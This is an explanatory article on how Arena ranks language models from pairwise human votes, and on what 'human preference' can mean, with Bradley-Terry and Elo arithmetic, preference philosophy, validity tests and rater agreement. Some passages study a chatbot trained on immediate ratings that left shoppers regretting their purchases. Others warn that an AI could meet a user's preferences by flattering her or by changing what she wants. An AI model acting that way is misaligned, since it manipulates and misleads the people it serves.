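# Human preference as a ground truth for ranking language models, and the problem of disagreement among raters

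## How do people's votes become a ranking of language models?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Many public rankings of these models use pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. Software then uses many of these choices to calculate a score for each model and ranks the models by score. The best-known of these rankings comes from Arena, a website where anyone can question AI models for free and vote on the answers. Arena was originally called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena until January 2026.

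### Where the method came from

LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. Developers at the time tested language models mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that a program can mark. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, objected that fixed questions leak over time into the text that models learn from, and that questions with one right answer are not much like what people ask a chatbot. A request such as "make this letter to my landlord firmer" has no answer key. The group's launch post, also called *Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2023), had noted that it is very hard to write a program that grades replies to such requests, so people typically have to judge them. Asking people which of two replies is better, rather than for marks out of ten, avoids the need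 for thousands of strangers to share a grading standard.

Chiang and colleagues sorted benchmarks by where the questions come from and by whether the answers are scored against ground truth, meaning a reference that a measurement treats as correct, or against human preference. In this scheme, preference is a substitute for ground truth when no correct answer exists. In a presentation for the machine-learning conference ICML, they called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". That is a much bigger claim, and the shift is easy to miss.

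The first leaderboard, from May 2023, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13b on top. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across its whole platform, which also ranks models for coding, search, images and video. Others have copied the format for tasks that have no answer key. Copilot Arena compares code completions inside programmers' editors, SciArena compares answers drawn from the scientific literature, and *DSArena* (2026) compares whole data-analysis reports.

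Arena is now a company that earns its money from the firms it ranks. Since September 2025 it has sold a service called AI Evaluations, which gives model developers and other businesses detailed performance analyses based on feedback from Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. In October investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In announcing the funding, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it is taking on that role. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the announcement in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has a stake in keeping the developers it ranks as customers, although selling to them does not by itself change the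 votes of people who don't know which model is which.

### One vote, from prompt to record

When a visitor submits a prompt, Arena sends it to two models and shows the replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations can't influence it. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but Arena excludes those votes from its public rankings, according to its *FAQ*.

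The platform chooses which two models answer a visitor's prompt. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pair that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their simulation, estimating the win rates between models to a set precision took 4,400 votes under this rule and 6,800 under random pairing. The reduction was slight for the scores themselves, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. Some models appear under code names because developers use Arena to test them before release. A developer can test several versions there and choose which to release, and only released versions get public scores.

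Since March 2026 Arena has also turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena kept the votes and corrected for both biases statistically.

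Arena discards some votes before it calculates the ranking. It drops conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and since September 2025 it has also dropped voters whose pattern of choices is statistically unusual. Chiang and colleagues had tried an early version of such a filter, which compares each new voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 who had behaved abnormally, for example by typing "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one ordinary user. This kind of filter catches people who vote at random, but in principle it could also catch a careful voter with consistent but unusual tastes, because that person's votes also differ from earlier ones.

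### From votes to scores

What remains is a long list of results: this model beat that one, these two tied. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the list. This is a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one number and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two numbers. If model A has the number a and model B has b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If models a and b have equal scores, the chance that a beats b is one half. As a's score rises further above b's, that chance approaches one without reaching it. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every model's score changes nothing, and a score on its own has no meaning. Excellent models and poor ones could therefore produce the same table of scores, so readers cannot tell from it whether the answers were any good.

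Software estimates the scores by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote in the record, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record. The software adjusts the scores until that product is as large as possible. In practice, it maximizes the sum of the logarithms, which gives the same scores. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

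Suppose there are only two models, and A wins 64 of 100 votes while B wins 36. The best-fitting difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 64/36, or 0.575. The result would be the same if A had 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses, because each tie counts as half a win for each model, which adds 14 to each side.

Adding a third model shows how the fitting handles missing or inconsistent votes. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. If nobody has compared A with C, the formula adds the two score differences and predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time. This is how Arena can rank hundreds of models even though few voters have seen most of the possible pairs. Now suppose 100 people compare A with C, and A wins only 64 of those votes too. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results. The best fit predicts that A beats B 60% of the time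 and C 68% of the time. These predictions match A's total of 128 wins but are slightly off for each pair, and the published scores don't show this error.

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that Arena would draw that pair. This keeps frequent pairs from dominating the ranking. Arena's software can also add terms to the difference a − b. One such term represents the advantage of being on the left in the converted chats. The fit estimates the size of this advantage from the votes, so it is no longer counted in the models' scores. Arena's "style control" does the same for features such as an answer's length and formatting.

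For display, Arena converts the scores to the scale of the Elo system, which chess players have used for decades. It multiplies each number by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adds a constant to bring the results into a familiar range. On this scale the formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the displayed scores. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64. So 100 points mean that the higher model wins about 64% of the time, which matches the two-model example above: 0.575 times 174 is 100. For a gap of 15 points, 10^(−0.0375) is 0.917, and the chance is 52%. A difference that looks substantial in a four-digit score can be very close to a coin toss.

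The site still uses the Elo scale from its first months, when LMSYS also calculated ratings with the Elo method. That method processes results in order and adjusts both ratings after each one, in proportion to how far the result differed from what the ratings predicted. Recent games therefore count more than old ones, which suits chess players because their skill changes. LMSYS found the ratings unstable and explained why it changed methods in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from that December. It had the full record of votes, and most models do not change, so the order of the votes should not matter.

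The second reason may not hold for models that a company runs on its own servers and can alter without notice. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that implies the March version would win 57% of the time against the June version. LMSYS could not say at first whether people really preferred the older version. The voters and their prompts might have changed between the two versions' time on the site, or the older version might have faced easier opponents, since it had left the site before newer models arrived.

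### How firm is the order?

A score from a limited number of votes is an estimate, and Arena prints a margin of error beside it. The margin gives a 95% confidence interval. If Arena repeated the vote collection many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited similar votes would produce. Halving the margin takes about four times as many votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a margin of 5 points on 27,189 votes in early September 2026 and 4 points on 45,315 votes in late November.

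Those figures come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's boards. Its top ten for text in the week to 22 November looked like this (the words in brackets are the effort settings at which the models ran):

| Rank | Model | Company | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
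| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 |
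| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

The top two models still had the same scores a week later. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, so the formula predicts that Carbon will win 51 times in 100. It predicts 54 wins in 100 against the tenth model, which is 26 points behind Carbon, and 56 in 100 against the thirtieth, which scores 1482 and is 45 points behind. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model that scores 1305, it predicts only 78 wins in 100 for Carbon.

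Arena used to let models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlapped. It now gives every model its own rank and shows the uncertainty in a second column, the rank spread. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own.

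The table gives enough information to work out some of these rank spreads. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No model's interval lies wholly above it, and two others, Argon's and Neon's, reach above 1517, so Carbon could be anywhere from first to third. Argon could be first to fourth. Neon's interval runs from 1504 to 1522, and the intervals of all nine other models reach above 1504, so its spread is at least first to tenth. Arena calls two models tied when their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their score intervals don't. Argon's interval (1515 to 1525) is entirely above that of Claude Opus 5.5 (1500 to 1512), but the two models tie because Argon's worst possible rank is fourth and Opus 5.5's best is third.

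On smaller leaderboards, scores can be too uncertain to rank the models reliably. In December 2025, the top model on the French-language version of LMArena's *Text Arena* had 377 votes, a score of 1518 ± 33 and a possible rank anywhere from 1 to 23.

The top models usually have close scores. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* for the week to 6 September 2026, the top ten text models were within 15 points of each other, from Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 to the tenth model at 1492. According to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, three different models then held first place in about a month: Claude Opus 5.5 from 27 September, Gemini 4 Argon four days later, and Gemini 4 Carbon from 29 October. Argon's score fell from 1525 at entry to 1520 by late November, a drop nearly as large as the gap between it and Carbon.

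The margins cover only the error due to chance in which votes came in. Even when nine million votes make the average very precise, the margins don't show how much it would change with different voters, different prompts or a different formula.

### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry model assigns one number to each language model and none to the voter or the prompt, though the prompt affects the results. Chiang and colleagues compared an early GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 on small samples from different topics, using another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. An overall score combines such results in proportions set by what Arena's visitors ask about. Arena publishes separate boards for some fields, which helps account for differences between prompts, but each board still treats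 all voters as interchangeable.

Chiang and colleagues knew that the formula might not describe real votes, so they computed the confidence intervals with a method that remains valid in large samples even when the formula is wrong. In that case, the intervals are for the scores that make the formula fit the votes best, and that fit may still be poor. The intervals don't show whether those scores measure a quality that the models have.

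The 64% win rate could arise in at least two ways. Voters may all want the same thing from an answer but judge it imperfectly, so that each picks the better model 64 times in 100. Or 64 in 100 voters may always prefer A and the other 36 always prefer B, with nobody making a mistake. Both cases produce a gap of 100 points with the same margin of error. Arena's votes are poorly suited to distinguishing them, because usually only the person who wrote the prompt judges that pair of answers. Reading the table as an order of merit assumes the first case, in which each model has a single quality that all voters perceive with random error.

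## What can "aligned with human preferences" mean?

If every voter on Arena were careful and the Bradley-Terry model fitted the votes perfectly, the leaderboard would show which models Arena's visitors tend to choose. But people use "aligned with human preferences" to mean at least four different things, so whether the top model is the best aligned would still depend on which meaning is used.

An invented example helps to distinguish these meanings. Rosa wants to open a café and pastes her figures into Arena. She expects monthly sales of $12,000, wages and supplies of $10,000 and rent of $250, which leaves a profit of $1,750. But she has mistaken the monthly rent of $3,000 for the yearly rent and divided it by twelve, so the café would actually lose $1,000 a month. Answer A praises the plan and suggests a loyalty card. Answer B points out that the rent looks far too low and asks her to check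 the lease. Rosa finds B discouraging and votes for A. A week later she reads the lease, sees the mistake and wishes she had taken B's advice.

### Four things a ranking might be true of

If we treat Rosa's choice as a recorded vote, it shows only that she picked A, which stays true whatever she learns later. A leaderboard of such votes summarizes what visitors clicked. It is hard to dispute if the software logged the clicks correctly, but it gives other people little reason to use the winning model.

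Population preference is what a named group of people would choose on average. Rosa's vote is then one observation in an estimate, for example of how many people with a small-business plan would choose A over B. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that such a claim has to specify whose preferences define success, and that researchers always estimate the target from a sample. They also show that an average can hide differences between groups. If two groups of equal size choose A 80% and 20% of the time, a prediction that swapped their rates would still match the overall figure of 50% exactly.

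Rosa's informed preference is what she would choose after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. She would choose B. Arena has no record of this preference because she voted before reading the lease.

Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she chooses it. So far, B serves them too. But suppose Rosa reads the lease, accepts that she will lose $1,000 a month, and opens the café anyway because the old people on her street have nowhere to sit. Her preference is now fully informed, but the café is using up her savings, so that preference arguably conflicts with her interests.

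Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how far first impressions can differ from informed judgements. They trained two shopping chatbots from the same base model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that raters like. One chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings that also took account of how the purchase turned out. During training, another language model stood in for the human customers and raters. They then asked 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to learn about the products from the chatbot.

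Shoppers gave the first chatbot an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 right after deciding. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%. The second chatbot averaged 3.69 before buyers learned this and 3.71 after, with a regret rate of 23%. A leaderboard built on the immediate ratings would have ranked the first chatbot slightly above the second, even though the first was worse.

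The size of that gap doesn't generalize to Arena. Liang and colleagues trained the first chatbot in a way they expected to cause the problem, and they told shoppers what to want, so being informed had a clear meaning. Rosa's case can also be checked with arithmetic, but most requests for advice or a poem have no such test.

The timing of the question also matters. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues from research in psychology that feedback given straight after a conversation may put too much weight on surface qualities and too little on results. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a standard of "reflective endorsement", which is how far a person still supports what happened, judged by her preferences at a chosen later time. The verdict depends on the time chosen. Rosa wishes a week later that she had picked B, but if she is running a profitable second café five years later, she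 may be glad that nobody talked her out of the first.

### What a vote assumes about the voter

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do, such as renting a shop, and collect stated preferences by asking people, such as in a survey. A vote on Arena is more like a survey response, even though it looks like a choice. Both models' answers are already on the screen, so Rosa gets nothing extra from the one she votes for and loses nothing by voting carelessly.

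To get from either kind of preference to a number, researchers commonly assume that people choose what they value most but make random errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the version that is most common in machine learning, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(βU). Here U is the option's expected utility, meaning how much she values what she expects to get from it, and β is how reliably she picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the better option. With two answers, the probabilities must add up to one, so

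P(A) = e^(βU_A) / (e^(βU_A) + e^(βU_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to β times a utility. Anyone who reads Arena's scores as degrees of preference satisfaction assumes that voters choose in roughly this way.

The votes determine only the product of β and U. A win rate of 64% requires a difference of 0.575 in that product. The utilities could differ by 0.575 with β at 1, or by 5.75 with β at 0.1, in which case the difference is large but voters are bad at noticing it. The same 64% also fits β = −1 with the utilities reversed, which describes people who tend to choose what they value less. Hardly anyone believes that about voters in general, but the votes give no grounds for rejecting it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude such readings.

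### Gabriel's six targets

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated six things that designers might want an AI system to align with. Applied to Rosa, they give different instructions:

| Target | The system does... | In Rosa's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she literally asks | She typed "What do you think of my plan?", so any opinion will do |
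| Expressed intentions | what she means | She wants to know whether the café can work |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | She keeps choosing encouragement, so encourage her |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | Point out the rent |
| Interests | what is best for her, objectively | Protect her savings, even if she would rather have the café |
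| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Point out the rent, and refuse to help hide the loss from a lender |

A ranking by votes comes closest to revealed preferences, and Gabriel has several objections to those, two of them practical. Many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, which is a more general form of the difficulty with β and U. Behaviour is also reliable evidence only about choices people have faced, so it is a poor guide to emergencies, where a mistake may matter most.

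The others concern authority, or why someone's choice of a thing should give a machine a reason to provide it. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience, and some want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others should live, including malicious ones, and satisfying these can take away other people's freedom or happiness. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less. Similarly, a speaker of a language that chatbots handle badly might happily vote for an answer that an English speaker would reject.

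Informed preferences avoid the errors that come from ignorance and bad reasoning. But nobody can observe what a person would want if she knew more, so somebody has to estimate it by correcting the preferences she actually has. Informed preferences can also be harmful, since a fraudster who knows all the facts still prefers the more convincing scam letter.

Gabriel is more sympathetic to interests, since people broadly agree that health, shelter, education and relationships are part of a good life. He thinks AI should not act against human interests. But it may be in someone's interest to steal, and one person's interests conflict with another's, so interests alone are not enough. He finally turns to values. People disagree about these, so he proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. This still requires combining their judgements,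 and Arrow's theorem about voting limits how that can be done.

### Is getting what you want good for you?

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. If it is, a ranking by preference is also a ranking by benefit, at least when the votes express the preferences correctly. Otherwise, showing that what people chose is good for them takes a separate argument.

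Sen (1977) attacked the first view in *Rational Fools*. His argument depends on separating self-interest, sympathy and commitment, as Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. Rosa might open the café for any of these reasons. She may want the profit, which is self-interest. She may feel sad when she sees lonely neighbours, so that cheering them up cheers her up too, which is sympathy. Or she may think the street ought to have such a place and open it although she would be happier keeping her old job, which is commitment. An economist who watches her sign the lease observes the same choice in each case and infers the same preference, even though she is trying to make her own life better only in the first two.

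Sen called the habit of ignoring these differences "definitional egoism". If an economist defines a person's utility as whatever her choices maximize, then she counts as pursuing her own utility whenever her choices are consistent. Her egoism follows from the definition, so we learn nothing about her from it.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, also reject the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. People's preferences aren't always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. But they argue that people's preferences are evidence of what benefits them when they are concerned with their own good and judge it reasonably well. Rosa's vote fails the second condition because she had the rent wrong, though it is still evidence that A was nicer to read.

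*Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) also treats a preference as more than a click. It defines a preference as a person's comparison of options in light of everything that matters to her, and calls the theory that choices reveal preferences "completely untenable". One reason is that choices also depend on beliefs. Rosa chose A partly because she believed her rent was $250, so her choice alone can't show whether she values encouragement above accuracy.

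*Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence of welfare, or at least the best evidence available. Showing the same for a leaderboard would take a study comparing people's votes with how things went for them afterwards.

The economist John Harsanyi tried to repair preference theory rather than replace it. The synopsis of his 1992 working paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones and uses drug addiction as a test case. He later argued that moral and policy judgements should rest on informed preferences, not actual preferences or happiness. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* replies that his reasoning, followed to its conclusion, supports using happiness instead.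 Part of the problem is that if a father wants his daughter to do well purely for her sake, adding his preference to hers counts her welfare twice.

Harsanyi's approach still has supporters. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. If so, Rosa could not be wrong about her own good once she knew all the relevant facts and had reasoned well about them. Hausman and McPherson's view implies that she still could be, and that evidence such as her bank statements and her health could count against her considered choice.

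### Did the voter have a preference to record?

So far Rosa has had a definite preference, even if a badly informed one. Psychologists have reason to doubt that people usually do. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. They typically chose a good chance of a small win but put the higher price on a small chance of a large one. If people had a fixed order of preference, choosing and pricing should give the same order. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

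Population preference may depend on how people are asked. If Arena had asked for scores out of ten, the same people might have ranked the same models differently, and it is not obvious which ranking would be the true one.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies. In 683 cases, one person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The paper then examines 44 of these inconsistent cases, in which the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same.

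They attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. For example, one person scored a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 cases looked like constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

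The researchers relied on their own judgement of what in a reply people could have opinions about, and they sorted only cases already known to be inconsistent. The data are also ratings, not pairwise comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

They also accept that a wavering preference can be worth recording. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of settings can reasonably be said to have a weak preference for A. That description is misleading when the choice changes with something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers. Arena, for example, found that voters favour the answer on the left. Rosa's vote may be another example. If she had first been asked which answer she would show to her bank manager, she might have voted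 for B without learning anything new about the rent.

### Preferences as evidence of something else

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI, even when people have them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A preference is only an ordering of two options. It contains no information about why one comes out ahead.
2. People arrive at the ordering by judging the options under richer concepts, such as honest, helpful or funny, and then weighing these judgements against each other. Social norms influence the result.
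3. The weighing depends on the situation, and sometimes people can't complete it.
4. The result also changes as people learn, adapt to their circumstances or deliberately take up new values. Preferences alone can't determine which of a person's successive preferences should count.
5. Preferences are therefore evidence of the values, norms and reasons behind them. An AI system should align with standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

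The third step contradicts the assumption that every answer can be placed on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks serious poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone might prefer neither country without regarding them as equally good. Rosa could be in this position if she valued both A's kindness and B's usefulness but could not rank them. If she pressed Arena's tie button, her vote would count the same as if she had found the answers equally good.

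Their fourth step also limits how useful informed preferences can be. Learning about the rent corrects a mistake, so it seems reasonable to trust Rosa's later preference over her earlier one. But if she spends a year talking to a flattering chatbot and comes to want nothing but praise, her later preferences are not better informed. An AI system designed to satisfy her later preferences could succeed by changing what she wants.

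Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish judging a thing good of its kind from preferring it all things considered, which is particularly useful for interpreting votes. In RLHF, developers typically ask raters how well an answer follows its instructions, or how helpful or harmless it is. The raters are applying a standard, and needn't be reporting what they want for themselves or for the world. A voter may correctly judge that one scam letter is more convincing than another while wishing that neither existed. In one of the paper's examples, most users say that they would personally enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. They may still think such a model shouldn't exist once they consider the law and the stories' authors.

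Arena asks voters which answer is better but doesn't specify in what respect, and neither does Rosa's prompt. A is better as encouragement and B is better as a financial check, so two voters could agree about every property of both answers and still disagree about which is better. Adding up such votes mixes judgements made by different standards.

I would suggest to a sceptic of preferences that the weak point in the argument is the move to the last step.

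Preferences don't lack authority just because people build them out of reasons. Voters have reasons too, and the count still decides who takes office. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also need to claim that a ranking or a training run is more like an inquiry into what makes a good assistant than like an election. That is plausible for Rosa's rent, where there is something to find out. It is less plausible for the tone of a birthday poem, where what matters most is whether she likes it. They allow for this, since they think that in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, so a single score can be adequate.

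### The case for taking people at their word

The strongest defence of preferences is that any other standard needs someone to apply it. Harsanyi started from what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the final test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. He set it out in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He also held that people can be mistaken about their own preferences, so his test is what they themselves would want if they knew the facts and had reasoned carefully.

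Part of the case is that Rosa knows how much she hates her present job, how much she can afford to lose and whether her sister would lend her money, while an expert who marks answer B as correct does not. Rosa may also have already suspected the rent was wrong and wanted help with the loyalty card. People who write grading rules for chatbots have to guess at such things for millions of strangers.

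Another part is about respect. Adults are entitled to make bad business decisions, and a system that steers them towards what somebody else considers good for them treats them as less than competent, even when it steers them well. Power matters too, because whoever defines "interests" or "good assistance" for a widely used model influences many lives, and the companies that build the models are the most likely to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an AI built to optimize everyone's welfare could end in a "tyranny of creator values", which is why they want the people affected to negotiate the standards. But negotiators have to ask people what they would accept, so the process still depends on preferences, in this case preferences about standards.

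These arguments support some uses of votes better than others. Autonomy gives Rosa authority over her own café and which chatbot she uses, but not over what the next person with a faulty business plan should hear. A public leaderboard uses her vote as advice to that person. Showing Rosa the lease before she votes respects her autonomy, because she still makes the decision. The objection to experts is much stronger when they replace her choice with their own.

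### Testing answers when nobody knows the true value

Economists face a practical version of this problem when governments want to know what a cleaner river is worth to the people who live near it. Clean rivers have no market price, so economists ask people whether they would vote for a clean-up at a given cost in taxes. Economists have developed tests for judging the answers without knowing the true value, and *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes using these tests on language models.

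A survey has content validity if it describes the good, the payment and the decision clearly and credibly. Construct validity requires answers to agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and to move in the direction that theory predicts (theoretical validity). Criterion validity compares the answers with something closer to the truth, such as real payments. Reliability is whether repeating the survey produces similar answers. Economists also check whether the format rewards truthful answers (incentive compatibility) and whether people believe the survey will have consequences.

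Alexander and Kling tried some of these tests on six models. They told each model that it was advising a household and asked it to vote yes or no on water-quality policies costing from $20 to $3,000 a year in tax. Theory predicts fewer yes votes as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials, even at $3,000 for a household with an income of $75,000. When they had earlier asked it for the highest tax worth paying at an income of $100,000, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Detecting this inconsistency doesn't require knowing the value of clean water.

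The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score. Yet at an income of $75,000, their valuations averaged about four and six times those of human respondents, respectively. Alexander and Kling stress that passing the tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct.

They test the answers of models, but economists designed the tests for people, and they can be applied to Arena's voters as well. Each helps with some readings of the ranking and not with others:

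| Test | What it would ask about votes | Reading it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do voters understand "better" in the same way? | Population preference |
| Reliability | Would a voter make the same choice next week? | Population preference |
| Convergent validity | Do choices and marks out of ten give the same order? | Population preference |
| Theoretical validity | Do votes respond to a factual error, and ignore which answer is on the left? | Informed preference |
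| Criterion validity | Do votes match choices made after checking the facts, or later results? | Informed preference and, in part, interests |
| Incentives and consequences | Do voters have a reason to be honest and careful? | Population and informed preference |

Claims about recorded votes require an accurate log but none of these tests. Claims about population preference also require a suitable sample, because a perfectly reliable voter may belong to the wrong population. Reliability can't replace content validity either, because repeating a question won't reveal that raters interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that two people can each answer consistently even if one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

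Arena's design protects reasonably well against dishonest votes, because blind voting makes it hard to favour a company deliberately. It does less to encourage careful votes, since voters face no penalty for a hasty vote and a single vote barely changes a score based on thousands.

To test informed preference, a researcher could borrow the economists' scope test, which checks whether people value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. The researcher could delete the sentence about the rent from answer B and ask people with Rosa's figures to choose between the two versions. If they prefer the version without the warning, they may be responding to its tone or its length, and a second experiment that holds those constant could show which. Showing them the lease and asking again would test criterion validity, much like the second rating that Liang and colleagues collected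 from their shoppers.

Such checks are not yet routine for language-model tests of any kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition, with "harmlessness" as one example.

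The interests reading is the hardest to test. A researcher could follow a few hundred people like Rosa for two years, some with advice like A's and some with advice like B's, and compare their income, debts, health and satisfaction with life. If the B group did better on all of these, it would be good evidence that B served their interests. If the B group had more money but regretted never having tried, the researcher would have to decide how much each result counts towards a good life, which no validity test can settle.

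## How often do raters disagree, and why?

To tell imperfect judgement from real differences in taste, researchers need several people to judge the same pair of answers. That rarely happens on Arena, so most of the evidence about disagreement comes from paid raters.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose Ana and Ben compare 100 pairs of answers and choose the same one in 65. That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, allows for this:

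κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters chose independently at their usual rates. Ana and Ben each pick answer A half the time. By chance they would both pick A on 25% of the pairs and both pick B on another 25%, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.15/0.5, or 0.30. Out of 100 pairs, they match as often as two people who always agreed on 30 and tossed coins for the other 70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

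The same 65% agreement can give different kappas. If Ana and Ben could also call a tie, and each chose A 40% of the time, B 40% and a tie 20%, chance agreement would be 36% and kappa would be 0.45. If they could not call a tie and both picked A 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be slightly negative.

Two variants are common. Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement, such as "A is much better" against "B is much better", more heavily than a small one. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic as kappa but works for more than two raters, even when some skip items.

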